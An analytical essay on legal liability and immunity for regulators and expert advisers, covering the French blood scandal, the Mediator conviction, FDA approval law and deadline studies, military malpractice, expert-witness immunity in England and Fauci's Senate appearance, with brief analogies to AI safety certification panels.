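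Warning a superior was not a sufficient defence. Allain's letter of January 1985 was accurate and early, but it also proved that he knew what the centre was concealing from its patients. Abe was acquitted, although he treated his patient in the same months that Garretta was using up his stock. The French defendants could hardly blame the limits of scientific knowledge, because their own documents described the products as contaminated.

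### The ministers and the remaining cases

The three ministers of 1985 stood trial in February 1999 before a new court of three judges and twelve members of parliament. The main accusation concerned tests for screening blood donors, not the heat treatment of blood products. On 9 May 1985, the office of the prime minister, Laurent Fabius, had asked for a delay in handling an American company's application. A French competitor, Diagnostics Pasteur, was still preparing its own test. The French test was approved in June and the American one in July, and screening became compulsory on 1 August. Between 300 and 600 people were exposed to the virus during the alleged delay, according to *Victims' rage at Aids trial verdict* (Lichfield, 1999).

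The court cleared Fabius, accepting that he had sped up screening, and cleared the social affairs minister, Georgina Dufoix. It convicted the junior health minister, Edmond Hervé, in two cases but did not punish him.

The public prosecutor had twice asked for the charges to be dropped, arguing that the ministers had received neither clear information about the risk nor definite proposals for dealing with it. The evidence for this included an admission at the 1992 trial by Hervé's adviser, Claude Weisselberg, that he had not passed on warnings as quickly as he might have. But if ministers are not liable for risks nobody told them about, their advisers can protect them by delaying bad news. The Japanese courts reduced this risk by also asking what Matsumura could easily have found out.

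A separate criminal investigation for poisoning, reopened in 1994, covered ministerial advisers, senior officials and doctors. Brunet was among the suspects despite his early written warning, and doctors abroad protested because he had raised the alarm repeatedly. The investigation of the officials ended without a trial when the Court of Cassation confirmed the dismissal of the case on 18 June 2003 (Grands Avocats' *Affaire du sang contaminé*).

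### How early the danger was clear enough

The French state also faced compensation claims, and its administrative courts disagreed about when it should have acted. The dates they chose differ from the Japanese ones by up to a year.

| Defendant | Court | Was the danger clear enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | Tokyo District Court, 2001 | Not in May and June 1985 | Acquitted |
| Matsumura | Tokyo District Court, 2001 | Not in May and June 1985, but by the end of that year | Convicted over the 1986 infection only |
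| French state | Paris administrative court of appeal, 1992 | From 12 March 1985 | Liable for gross fault |
| French state | Conseil d'Etat, 1993 | From 22 November 1984 | Liable for ordinary fault |

The French dates correspond to Brunet's two warnings. *Transfusion et responsabilité publique* (Lochak, 1993), a legal analysis, links the choice between them to the standard of fault. The court of appeal required gross fault, and inaction met that standard only once the officials had unequivocal notice of an exceptional risk. The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, held that any fault was enough because the state had such wide powers over transfusion. It could therefore require a ban as soon as the risk was serious, even before it was certain that every batch was contaminated.

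One claimant, Mr D., tested negative in August 1984 and positive in June 1985, after receiving unheated products from five deliveries between November and April. The court of appeal had ordered an expert to determine whether he was infected after 11 March, which was probably impossible to establish. The earlier date put all five deliveries within the period of liability, so he kept an award of two million francs.

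The Japanese judges were deciding whether to convict individuals, so they reasonably required a clearer danger than a court ordering a state to pay compensation. The availability of a substitute also helps to explain the dates. The Conseil d'Etat noted that heated products were already on the international market in November 1984. Judge Nagai noted that the Japanese approvals of December 1985 allowed the ministry to stop the old products without disrupting treatment. Even the Paris appeal judges, who kept Garretta in prison, said that a contaminated product might be justified if a haemophiliac's life was in immediate danger and there was no alternative.

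The courts gave some weight to the harm that withdrawing a treatment can do. A regulator who bans the only treatment for a fatal bleed may kill patients, and the courts did not require such a ban. They punished delay after a safer product existed, which gives officials less reason to ban medicines merely to protect themselves.

### The Mediator case

In a more recent French case, a Paris court convicted the national medicines agency itself of manslaughter and injury through negligence on 29 March 2021. The case concerned Mediator, a diabetes medicine sold by Servier that many doctors prescribed for weight loss and that damaged some patients' heart valves. The agency withdrew it only in 2009. According to the medical journal Prescrire, the court convicted the agency because it had possessed the necessary information since September 1998.

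The fine was €303,000, made up of the €225,000 maximum for the main offences and €78,000 for minor ones (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Procès du Mediator*). Prosecutors had requested only €200,000 (Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Procès Mediator*). The agency had accepted a share of responsibility during the trial. By its own account, it paid immediately, did not appeal, and attended the 2023 appeal trial only because some victims were claiming damages (ANSM's *Procès en appel du Médiator*, 2023). Servier's case went to appeal, where the judges increased its penalty to fines of about €9 million and ordered it to repay more than €415 million to health insurers. The company announced a further appeal (Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Servier condamné en appel à rembourser plus de 415 millions d'euros*).

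Convicting the agency avoided the difficulty that Matsumura's lawyers had raised. Many officials probably saw part of the evidence about Mediator over eleven years, so blaming one of them for the whole delay would have been arbitrary. But a fine on a public body only moves money between public budgets, and no official pays any of it, so the conviction matters mainly as a public finding of fault.

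Nine people faced charges of breaches of probity over the conflicts of interest. The hearings showed that agency officials, outside experts and Servier had constantly put consensus ahead of a quick withdrawal (Prescrire's *Mediator°* (2021)). Seeking consensus can delay a decision for years, even when nobody intends to hide a danger, because each new objection from the company becomes a reason for another discussion.

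The agency says it has since tightened its rules on conflicts of interest, takes no money from the health industry and has no company representatives on its governing bodies (ANSM's *Procès du Mediator* (2021)). These changes address the cause of the delay more directly than the fine did, but they do not remove a regulator's reluctance to withdraw a drug it has allowed for years, since every withdrawal raises the question of why it did not act sooner.

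## How the US drug regulator keeps approving medicines under threat of blame

A French court convicted France's medicines agency over its handling of the drug Mediator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about fifty new medicines in a typical year, along with vaccines and medical devices, and its staff keep signing approvals even though they know that some of these products will injure or kill people. US law makes it almost impossible for injured patients to sue reviewers personally, and it specifies what evidence is enough for approval. The agency can also correct an approval after the product goes on sale.

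### Whom an injured patient can sue

Most injured patients sue the manufacturer. A patient who also blames the FDA has to use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, much as they could sue a private employer. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

The patient can't sue the reviewer instead. In January 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Westfall v. Erwin* that federal employees were immune only when their work involved discretion. Congress overrode the ruling later that year by giving them immunity from negligence claims over anything they do within the scope of their job. If somebody sues a reviewer, the Attorney General can certify that the reviewer was acting within that scope, and the United States then takes the reviewer's place as defendant.

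The government can also invoke the discretionary-function exception, which bars any claim based on an official's use of discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". A patient whose claim fails on this ground still can't sue the reviewer, so some victims of a careless approval get no compensation from the government or its staff.

The Act covers only claims for damages, so it would not stop a criminal charge. But American prosecutors, unlike those at L'Aquila, generally have to prove more than ordinary negligence to win a conviction over a death.

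### The limit set by Berkovitz v. United States

On 10 May 1979, two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of Orimune, an oral polio vaccine from Lederle Laboratories. Within a month he had a severe case of polio, which left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a machine. A federal agency concluded that the vaccine had caused it. His family settled with Lederle and sued the government over the licence that another agency had granted for Orimune in 1963 and the FDA's later release of the batch containing his dose.

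The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* argued that the exception barred claims over the FDA's licensing of vaccines. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the idea that the exception protects everything a regulator does. Under its test, a judge first asks whether a law, regulation or agency policy prescribed what the official had to do. If so, the official had no discretion, and the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the exception protects it only if it was the kind of choice that involves weighing public policy.

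| What the family might prove | Could the claim go ahead? |
|---|---|
| The agency licensed the vaccine without the required test data | Yes |
| It licensed the vaccine without checking it against the safety standards, or after finding that it failed them | Yes |
| It checked the vaccine and wrongly concluded that it passed | Only if the check left no room for policy judgment |
| The FDA had a policy of stopping every batch that failed, and knowingly released one | Yes |
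| The FDA chose a poor system for controlling batches | No |

An honest scientific mistake belongs in the third row of the table. The family said that checking the vaccine meant applying objective scientific standards, while the government said it involved considerable policy judgment. The justices left that question to the trial court. Oddly, under their test, the more purely scientific a judgment is, the weaker the government's immunity when the judgment is wrong.

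The polio regulations were unusually precise. One required the manufacturer to inject the vaccine into monkeys and compare its effect on their nervous systems with that of a reference product. Most drug approvals leave much more room for judgment because the FDA has to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, so the exception bars most claims over them. It would probably also protect a US agency from civil claims if it certified AI against a standard as open as "safely and controllably", even though vague law helped to convict the L'Aquila scientists at their first trial.

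Aircraft certification had received similar protection in 1984, in *Varig Airlines*. Victims of air accidents accused the Federal Aviation Administration of certifying aircraft without inspecting them. The Supreme Court held that the agency had made a policy decision to spot-check aircraft because its resources were limited. The ruling gives agencies some reason to keep inspections optional, since an agency can't breach a duty to inspect if it never took one on.

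### How the law covers outside advisers

For difficult applications, the FDA often asks a committee of outside doctors, scientists and statisticians to vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote.

Under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a legal reference site, voting members of every committee except the one on radiation from electronic products serve as special government employees and can receive a consultant's fee. NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* confirms that such advisers are federal employees. The Federal Tort Claims Act's definition of an employee includes people who serve an agency temporarily, so committee members should have the same immunity as full-time reviewers while they do committee work.

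Congress can also grant this status directly. Congressional Research Service (2008) lists statutes that treat volunteers or commission members as federal employees only for the purposes of the Act, which makes them immune under state tort law. Such a clause would be short, and it would protect members of an American AI panel from negligence suits without putting them on the civil service payroll. The Italian law of 2026 left it uncertain whether university professors on the Major Risks Commission had similar protection.

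Advisers do take on one personal risk, because criminal conflict-of-interest laws forbid them to take part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances. An adviser can be prosecuted for voting on a drug from a company in which they own shares, but is very unlikely to face charges for misreading a trial. It seems right to punish conflicts of interest more readily than mistakes, given the pressure that paying clients could put on certifiers at Brumadinho.

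### Why a reviewer can sign

Reviewers don't fear lawsuits because they have legal immunity, but they could still lose their reputations or face questions from a congressional committee. They can defend an approval by showing that it followed the rules.

The FDA approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use, and American law sets no numerical definition of "safe". The company has to supply the evidence, which since 1962 has included "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled trials that the drug works. *When the Alpha is the Omega* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2017) traces how the FDA came to rely on a statistical threshold of 0.05 to judge such trials. At that threshold, a drug with no effect will produce a statistically significant result by chance in 5% of trials, but in half of those the drug will look harmful, so it has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Kennedy-Shaffer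 defends the threshold as a useful tool, though many people call it arbitrary.

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two such trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. If the trials are independent, a drug that does nothing has a 1-in-40 chance of passing each and a 1-in-1,600 chance of passing both. A reviewer who approves a drug on this evidence has a good defense if the drug later turns out to be useless.

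The evidence is much weaker on rare side effects. If a drug kills one user in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that none of them will die of it. People in the field know that trials can miss rare side effects, so one that appears after approval does not show that the reviewers were careless.

When the FDA approves a new drug, it also publishes its reviewers' reports, which record disagreements within the team, so a reviewer who objected can prove it years later.

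### Approvals that the agency can correct

About a third of the new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label (*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*). Doctors and journalists treat most of these actions as routine updates. The agency could hardly have functioned if they had treated each one as a scandal.

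The FDA can grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that suggests but doesn't prove that patients will live longer. The company must then run further trials, and the agency can withdraw the drug if those trials fail. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers the 52 new cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020. Thirty-three later received full approval, 11 left the market and 8 still had accelerated approval. The FDA took safety action on 36 of the drugs, typically about two years after approval, but only two were withdrawn for safety reasons.

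Accelerated approval lets a reviewer sign a statement that roughly means the drug is "probably worth it on present evidence". This is a weaker claim than declaring the drug safe, so it is easier to defend. The approach depends on someone checking the drug afterwards and being able to stop its sale.

The FDA can also attach conditions to a drug's use, such as regular laboratory tests or the enrolment of every patient in a central registry. A 2007 law gave the agency more power to order studies and label changes after approval. A review of 560 drugs found no significant change in the overall time to the first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier (AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*). Extra powers may make little difference if evidence of harm still takes years to accumulate.

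### The case that blame makes the agency too cautious

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument against the FDA. He reasoned that deaths from an approved drug reach the front page, while people who die waiting for a delayed drug rarely know it could have helped them. An official who wants a quiet career will therefore delay approval, so Friedman thought a drug regulator would almost inevitably be too cautious.

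It is hard to name an FDA reviewer who became famous for approving a good drug quickly. The agency's most celebrated reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, sparing thousands of American babies from severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal.

Sam Peltzman, another economist, found that the supply of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, with little sign that the drugs had become more effective. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries in those years, so the law probably caused only part of the fall. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, adds that in the longer term, strict standards make drugs more expensive to develop, so companies develop fewer of them.

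The main reply to Friedman's argument is that patients who are denied a drug are not always invisible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. People with a serious disease often know which drugs are in trials, and their organisations can lobby Congress alongside the manufacturers. In 1992 Congress answered such complaints with a law that set deadlines for the agency's reviewers. Friedman's argument works better for drugs whose future users don't yet know they will need them.

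### How many errors the agency should tolerate

Whether the FDA is too cautious depends partly on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug the FDA should accept for 25 of the most lethal diseases. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), under the same title, explains the method in detail.

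They first estimated how much harm each kind of mistake does to a patient. For a wrongly rejected drug, they used the severity of the disease, which they calculated as deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They assumed that a wrongly approved drug does nothing except cause side effects, and applied the same formula to the harm that medical treatment causes in the United States. This gave 0.07 for every drug.

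They then assumed that a new drug has an even chance of working. For each possible trial, defined by its number of patients and the result needed to pass, they added up the expected harm. This included the harm to trial patients who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits for a good one while the trial runs. The best trial has the lowest total.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug |
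|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% |
| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.35% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% |

The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial, whatever the disease. By one calculation, this is much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and somewhat too lenient for breast and prostate cancer drugs. The 2019 version of the calculation puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

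For pancreatic cancer, a threshold near 28% does less total harm than the conventional one because wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one. If the regulator judged 100 effective drugs and 100 ineffective ones using conventional trials with a 90% chance of detecting an effective drug, it would reject 10 effective drugs and approve 2 or 3 ineffective ones. Counting each wrong approval as one unit of harm and each wrong rejection as ten, the total is about 103. With the recommended trials, it would approve 28 ineffective drugs but reject only one effective one, for a total of about 40.

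The ratio of ten is the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on the assumption that an effective drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but many cancer drugs extend life by only weeks or months. If a pancreatic cancer drug removed only a tenth of the burden, the two mistakes would be about equally harmful. The paper's result is 4.53% for a type of viral pneumonia with that ratio and a similar number of patients. At that figure, the FDA would still be slightly too strict. Cancer drugs also tend to be more toxic than the average treatment, which would lower the figure further.

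The direction of the result is more certain than the exact numbers. Pharmalot, a news site covering the drug industry, reported that many academics agree a single threshold should not apply to every disease. But the calculation only partly supports the claim that blame makes the agency too cautious. Fear of blame should make reviewers too strict for every disease, but they appear too lenient with drugs for several common ones. The convention of using one fixed threshold explains that pattern better. Fear may still help keep the convention in place, since a reviewer who departed from it for pancreatic cancer would have to defend that choice personally.

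### Review deadlines and later safety problems

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to decide on 90% of applications on time, within six months for priority drugs and twelve months (later ten) for the rest. If it missed the target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis on a longer sample. They first looked at the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950. Among priority drugs still awaiting approval, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month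 level. Approvals showed no such peak before the law that set the deadlines.

They then followed 337 drugs approved after the deadlines took effect. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Manufacturers also discontinued more versions of these drugs, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

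Carpenter and colleagues explain the rush to approve drugs by how soon each kind of failure harms the agency. A missed deadline is obvious and soon hurts the agency's budget, while the damage from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Friedman assumed that officials expect no punishment for delay, but the 1992 law introduced one, and FDA reviewers responded by approving drugs sooner.

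FDA officials disputed the 2008 findings, and one of them, Clark Nardinelli, helped to write a response to the later paper. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the data and argued that the analysis had left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected both problems, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Safety withdrawals are rare, so moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result. The original link could also exist without deadlines causing harm, because reviewers probably take longest over the most worrying drugs, which then reach approval close to the deadline and cause more problems afterwards.

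A later study, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), partly avoids this objection by examining when drugs were approved. It found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, more than twice the share expected from an even spread. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

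The innocent explanation is weaker here because the timing of December does not depend on whether a drug raises concerns. This study did not retest the disputed FDA data, and reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug. Still, its results make it more likely that rushing does some damage. Together, the studies provide moderate evidence that pressure to finish leads to worse approvals, but the large odds ratios from 2012 are too fragile to rely on.

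### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. But in November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). With fewer reviewers and the same deadlines, the agency will be under more pressure to rush.

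The commissioner's voucher programme, launched in 2025, would have added to this pressure by promising selected companies a decision within one or two months. The FDA shelved it in November 2026, according to RAPS's *This Week*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists.

In 2026 the FDA also issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the guidance's presentation of this earlier knowledge as information rather than personal belief. Reviewers could use such methods to replace the even odds in Lo's calculation with evidence about the particular drug. In October the agency announced a new framework for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*,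 reported one analyst's view that it would leave investors with less of a "guessing game". Clearer rules also help reviewers, who can show that they followed them.

The agency's leaders have had much less job security than its reviewers have legal protection. Marty Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner was named to take over (Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. Immunity from lawsuits does not stop officials from losing their jobs when they lose political support, and an acting commissioner has little standing to defend an unpopular decision by the staff.

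Congress has to renew the user-fee law in 2027, and the November midterms could influence the terms (RAPS's *This Week at FDA*). Congress could use the renewal to tie the fees to the number of reviewers as well as to the speed of their decisions.

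## What happens when legal liability is removed or restored

FDA reviewers are immune from negligence suits and keep signing approvals, but there is no way to observe how the same reviewers would act without immunity. American military hospitals allow a better test because their doctors treat some patients who can sue and others who can't. English expert witnesses lost part of their immunity in a 2011 court ruling. Anthony Fauci, the immunologist who advised the White House during the COVID-19 pandemic, received a presidential pardon in 2025, and a year and a half later a Senate committee wanted him prosecuted.

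Legal exposure could change how experts do their work, whether they agree to do it, and how openly they talk about it. It may improve one of these while worsening another. For example, an expert who fears a lawsuit may check everything twice but say as little as possible.

### Soldiers who cannot sue their doctors

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court barred members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) gives the court's main reasons: lawsuits would draw judges into military discipline, and the government already compensates injured service members in other ways. Many lower courts have applied the rule to medical malpractice.

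A soldier whose operation goes wrong at a base hospital can't take the case to court, but the soldier's spouse could sue the United States over the same operation by the same surgeon.

| Patient | Treated at a base hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier on active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Spouse, child or retired soldier | Can sue | Can sue |

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this arrangement to measure how much care doctors provide only because they fear being sued. The study used the records of nearly 12 million people covered by the military health system between 2003 and 2013, and focused on hospital inpatients, whose treatment carries more legal risk.

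Base and civilian hospitals differ in many ways besides whether soldiers can sue, so Frakes and Gruber used the families and retirees to allow for those other differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that civilian hospitals spend 10% more than base hospitals on families, who can sue in both places, and 15% more on soldiers, who can sue only in the civilian ones. The first 10% comes from other differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 percentage points are probably due to the right to sue.

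Soldiers who go to a civilian hospital might still be sicker than those who stay on base, which would also raise the cost of their treatment. The closure of several base hospitals during the period helped with this problem, because many soldiers nearby then had to use civilian hospitals however ill they were, and gained the right to sue.

By both methods, patients who could not sue received roughly 5% less care, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, which first circulated the study. Most of the difference was in diagnosis, where doctors did 22% less testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence, in deaths over various periods or in hospital readmissions, that patients who could not sue fared worse. They describe the spending result as suggestive, and the evidence on outcomes does not rule out some harm.

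The effect is smaller than doctors' own accounts might suggest. *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, a survey of emergency doctors in Turkey, cites a review estimating that about three-quarters of doctors worldwide practise some defensive medicine. Both findings can be true, because a doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a month for legal reasons belongs to the three-quarters but adds very little to total spending. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the military study, the researchers also concluded that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on American health spending.

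The study is a limited guide to other experts. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a fixed salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and their active-duty patients are unusually healthy. When a soldier's spouse sues over care on a base, the government is the defendant, so the doctor does not pay damages. Families who move to a civilian hospital can sue a private doctor or hospital instead, but the comparison subtracts any extra caution this causes. The 5% is therefore closer to the effect of a claim against a doctor's employer than to the effect of personal liability, which could well be larger. The study also did not measure the effect of the fear of prison.

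A doctor also has to treat the patient somehow, whereas a safety panel can refuse to certify, or its members can decline to join. The study has no equivalent of either response. The military evidence suggests only that experts who can be sued will ask for more tests, many of which may not improve the result. An AI panel might likewise request more evaluations of a system, some of them useful mainly as proof that the panel had requested them.

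### The compensation scheme that left the ban on lawsuits in place

In December 2019 Congress gave service members a way to claim compensation for malpractice by military doctors. The law is named after Richard Stayskal, a soldier who believes that military doctors missed several chances to diagnose his lung cancer. The law did not restore legal liability, because it did not let service members sue. They file a claim with their own branch of the military and can usually appeal to a board inside the defence department. The Department of War's *Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026), a report to Congress, confirms that no court can review the final decision.

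In the year to September 2024, the department finished processing 80 claims and offered a settlement in 12. It rejected 25 because the care had met the required standard or had not caused the injury. It rejected another 27 because the claimant had not fixed problems with the filing, such as a missing expert's report. Most of the others were filed too late or came from people who were not entitled to claim.

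*The military has approved less than 10% of medical malpractice claims* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the services received 764 claims between 2020 and May 2026 and approved 73. By then they had paid out about $15 million of the $400 million that Congress set aside for a decade. The defence department rejected Stayskal's own claim in 2023.

One of the successful claimants, Lauren Palladini, was a 22-year-old army specialist when a trainee doctor cut an artery during her caesarean section in 2019. After repeated haemorrhages she needed a hysterectomy. She filed her claim in 2020 and won in April 2026, when officials accepted that her doctors had "breached the standard of care". Because of the ban on lawsuits, she spent six years dealing with the organisation that had injured her. Measuring outcomes by deaths alone misses permanent injuries like hers.

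The scheme is unlikely to have changed how military doctors practise, because it rarely pays out and the government bears the cost when it does. Repeating Frakes and Gruber's study in reverse, with soldiers gaining a right they had lacked, would require a much larger change in the law.

A later study complicates the finding that less care did no harm. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, compared how military and civilian hospitals treated women giving birth, using families' moves between bases with and without a hospital. Care off base used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. The study compared public and private provision, and civilian maternity wards may do better for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that care on military bases was cheaper only because it avoided waste.

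### Roy Meadow and the supply of expert witnesses

Expert witnesses have to decide whether to take part in a case, a decision military doctors rarely face about a patient's care. Most expert witnesses have another job, and they can stop accepting cases whenever the work seems too risky.

Sir Roy Meadow, a prominent British paediatrician, gave evidence for the prosecution in 1999 at the trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor accused of murdering her two baby sons. He told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure came from squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death. This calculation is valid only if the two deaths are unrelated, but brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent, because it is also extremely rare for a mother to murder two babies. The jury convicted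 Clark, and she spent more than three years in prison. An appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed some test results.

English law at the time protected Meadow from being sued over his evidence, but not from losing his licence. In July 2005 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, struck him off the register. A High Court judge reversed the decision in February 2006 and ruled that experts should generally be immune from professional discipline over their evidence. The Court of Appeal removed that immunity in October, but a majority of its judges agreed that Meadow's mistakes did not amount to serious professional misconduct, so he stayed on the register.

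Penny Cooper, a governor of the Expert Witness Institute, told the New Law Journal in 2011 that experts for the family courts were already in short supply and that Meadow's treatment had discouraged many of them. Cooper was well placed to hear such complaints, but the institute represents experts, and the remark doesn't show how many withdrew.

If Cooper was right, though, the paediatricians who withdrew were already completely immune from lawsuits over their evidence. They feared losing their careers and reputations. The shortage is therefore some evidence that legal exposure affects willingness to serve, if discipline counts as exposure. It is also evidence that immunity from civil claims is not enough to keep people serving. Clark's imprisonment gave paediatricians another reason to hesitate, since a conscientious doctor might also have been afraid of helping to convict an innocent parent.

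### Jones v Kaney

Cooper was reacting to a ruling in a much less dramatic case. In March 2001 a car hit a man named Jones, who suffered physical and psychiatric injuries. His solicitors instructed Sue Kaney, a clinical psychologist, who at first supported his account. She and the other side's expert later signed a joint statement saying Jones had been "deceptive and deceitful" in reporting his injuries. Jones settled for less than he had hoped to win, and sued Kaney for negligence. Kaney replied that expert witnesses could not be sued over their evidence.

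In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), five of the seven UK Supreme Court judges allowed Jones to sue his own expert witness. The traditional argument for immunity was that experts must tell the court the truth even when it damages the client's case, and might not do so if the client could sue them afterwards. Matrix Legal Support Service (2011), in *New Judgment*, explains that the majority thought this conflict unreal, because a client who hires an expert is paying for someone who will honour the duty to the court. The majority made the same point about barristers, who had lost their immunity in 2000. Lord Phillips, who led the majority, had not seen barristers become less ready to do their duty since then.

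Lord Hope and Lady Hale dissented. Lord Hope warned that experts would be "deterred from coming forward to give evidence" by the prospect of hostile lawsuits. According to the Law Gazette, the dissenters also complained that the majority relied on assumptions rather than evidence. They argued that nobody could say what removing the immunity would do, and that the court could not try it as an experiment and then change its mind, so the Law Commission and Parliament should decide.

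With so little evidence on either side, the result depended heavily on who had to prove their case. According to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, the majority started from the principle that every wrong should have a remedy, so anyone who wanted to keep an immunity had to justify it. The minority started from the existing rule and wanted a good reason to abandon it. The majority's starting point seems better, because an injured client's loss is certain and the withdrawal of experts was only a prediction. But the dissenters' criticism of the evidence was fair, and it also applied to their own prediction.

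English courts have continued to hear experts since 2011, so experts did not withdraw in large numbers. A smaller loss is much harder to detect, because two other changes would also have reduced the number of experts at work, whatever they thought of *Jones v Kaney*. Later in 2011 the government cut the fees that legal aid pays to experts, and a 2014 law restricted expert evidence in family courts to cases where it is necessary. In 2020 a working group set up by the head of the family courts reported that medical experts were still hard to find. Its explanations included poor pay, a lack of support from employers, and the fear of criticism by judges and newspapers. These explanations fit the experience after Meadow better than they fit Lord Hope's warning about lawsuits.

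The ruling also removed less immunity than its reputation suggests. New Law Journal's *Jones v Kaney* (2011) notes that experts kept their protection from defamation claims over their evidence, and that other witnesses kept their immunity. Less than a month later, a High Court judge upheld an expert's immunity in *Baxendale-Walker v Middleton*. *Jones v Kaney [2011] UKSC 13 and Baxendale-Walker v Middleton* (2011), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, argues that the two decisions do not really conflict, since *Jones v Kaney* concerned claims by an expert's own client.

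Sally Clark therefore could not have used *Jones v Kaney* to sue Meadow, who had given evidence for the other side. The ruling made experts liable again to the clients who hire them, but not to the people they can hurt most. An expert witness has a duty to the court, and a judge hears both sides, which limits the harm from this one-sided liability. A safety certifier has fewer such safeguards. If an AI developer could sue a panel for wrongly refusing a certificate, but the public could not sue over a false clearance, liability would push the panel towards the developer's view.

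### Fauci's pardon and his silence

Fauci directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for almost forty years and became the best-known scientific adviser of the pandemic. Republicans in Congress have long accused him of misconduct over both the response to the virus and its origins. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Joe Biden pardoned him for any federal offences he might have committed between 1 January 2014 and 19 January 2025. Prosecutors had not charged him with any.

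On 29 July 2026 Fauci appeared before the Senate's homeland security committee. Its chairman, Rand Paul, had repeatedly said that Fauci should end up "behind bars". In his opening statement, Fauci accused Paul of wanting him to say "something, anything" that could lead to a prosecution. He then declined to answer more than 100 questions, citing the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

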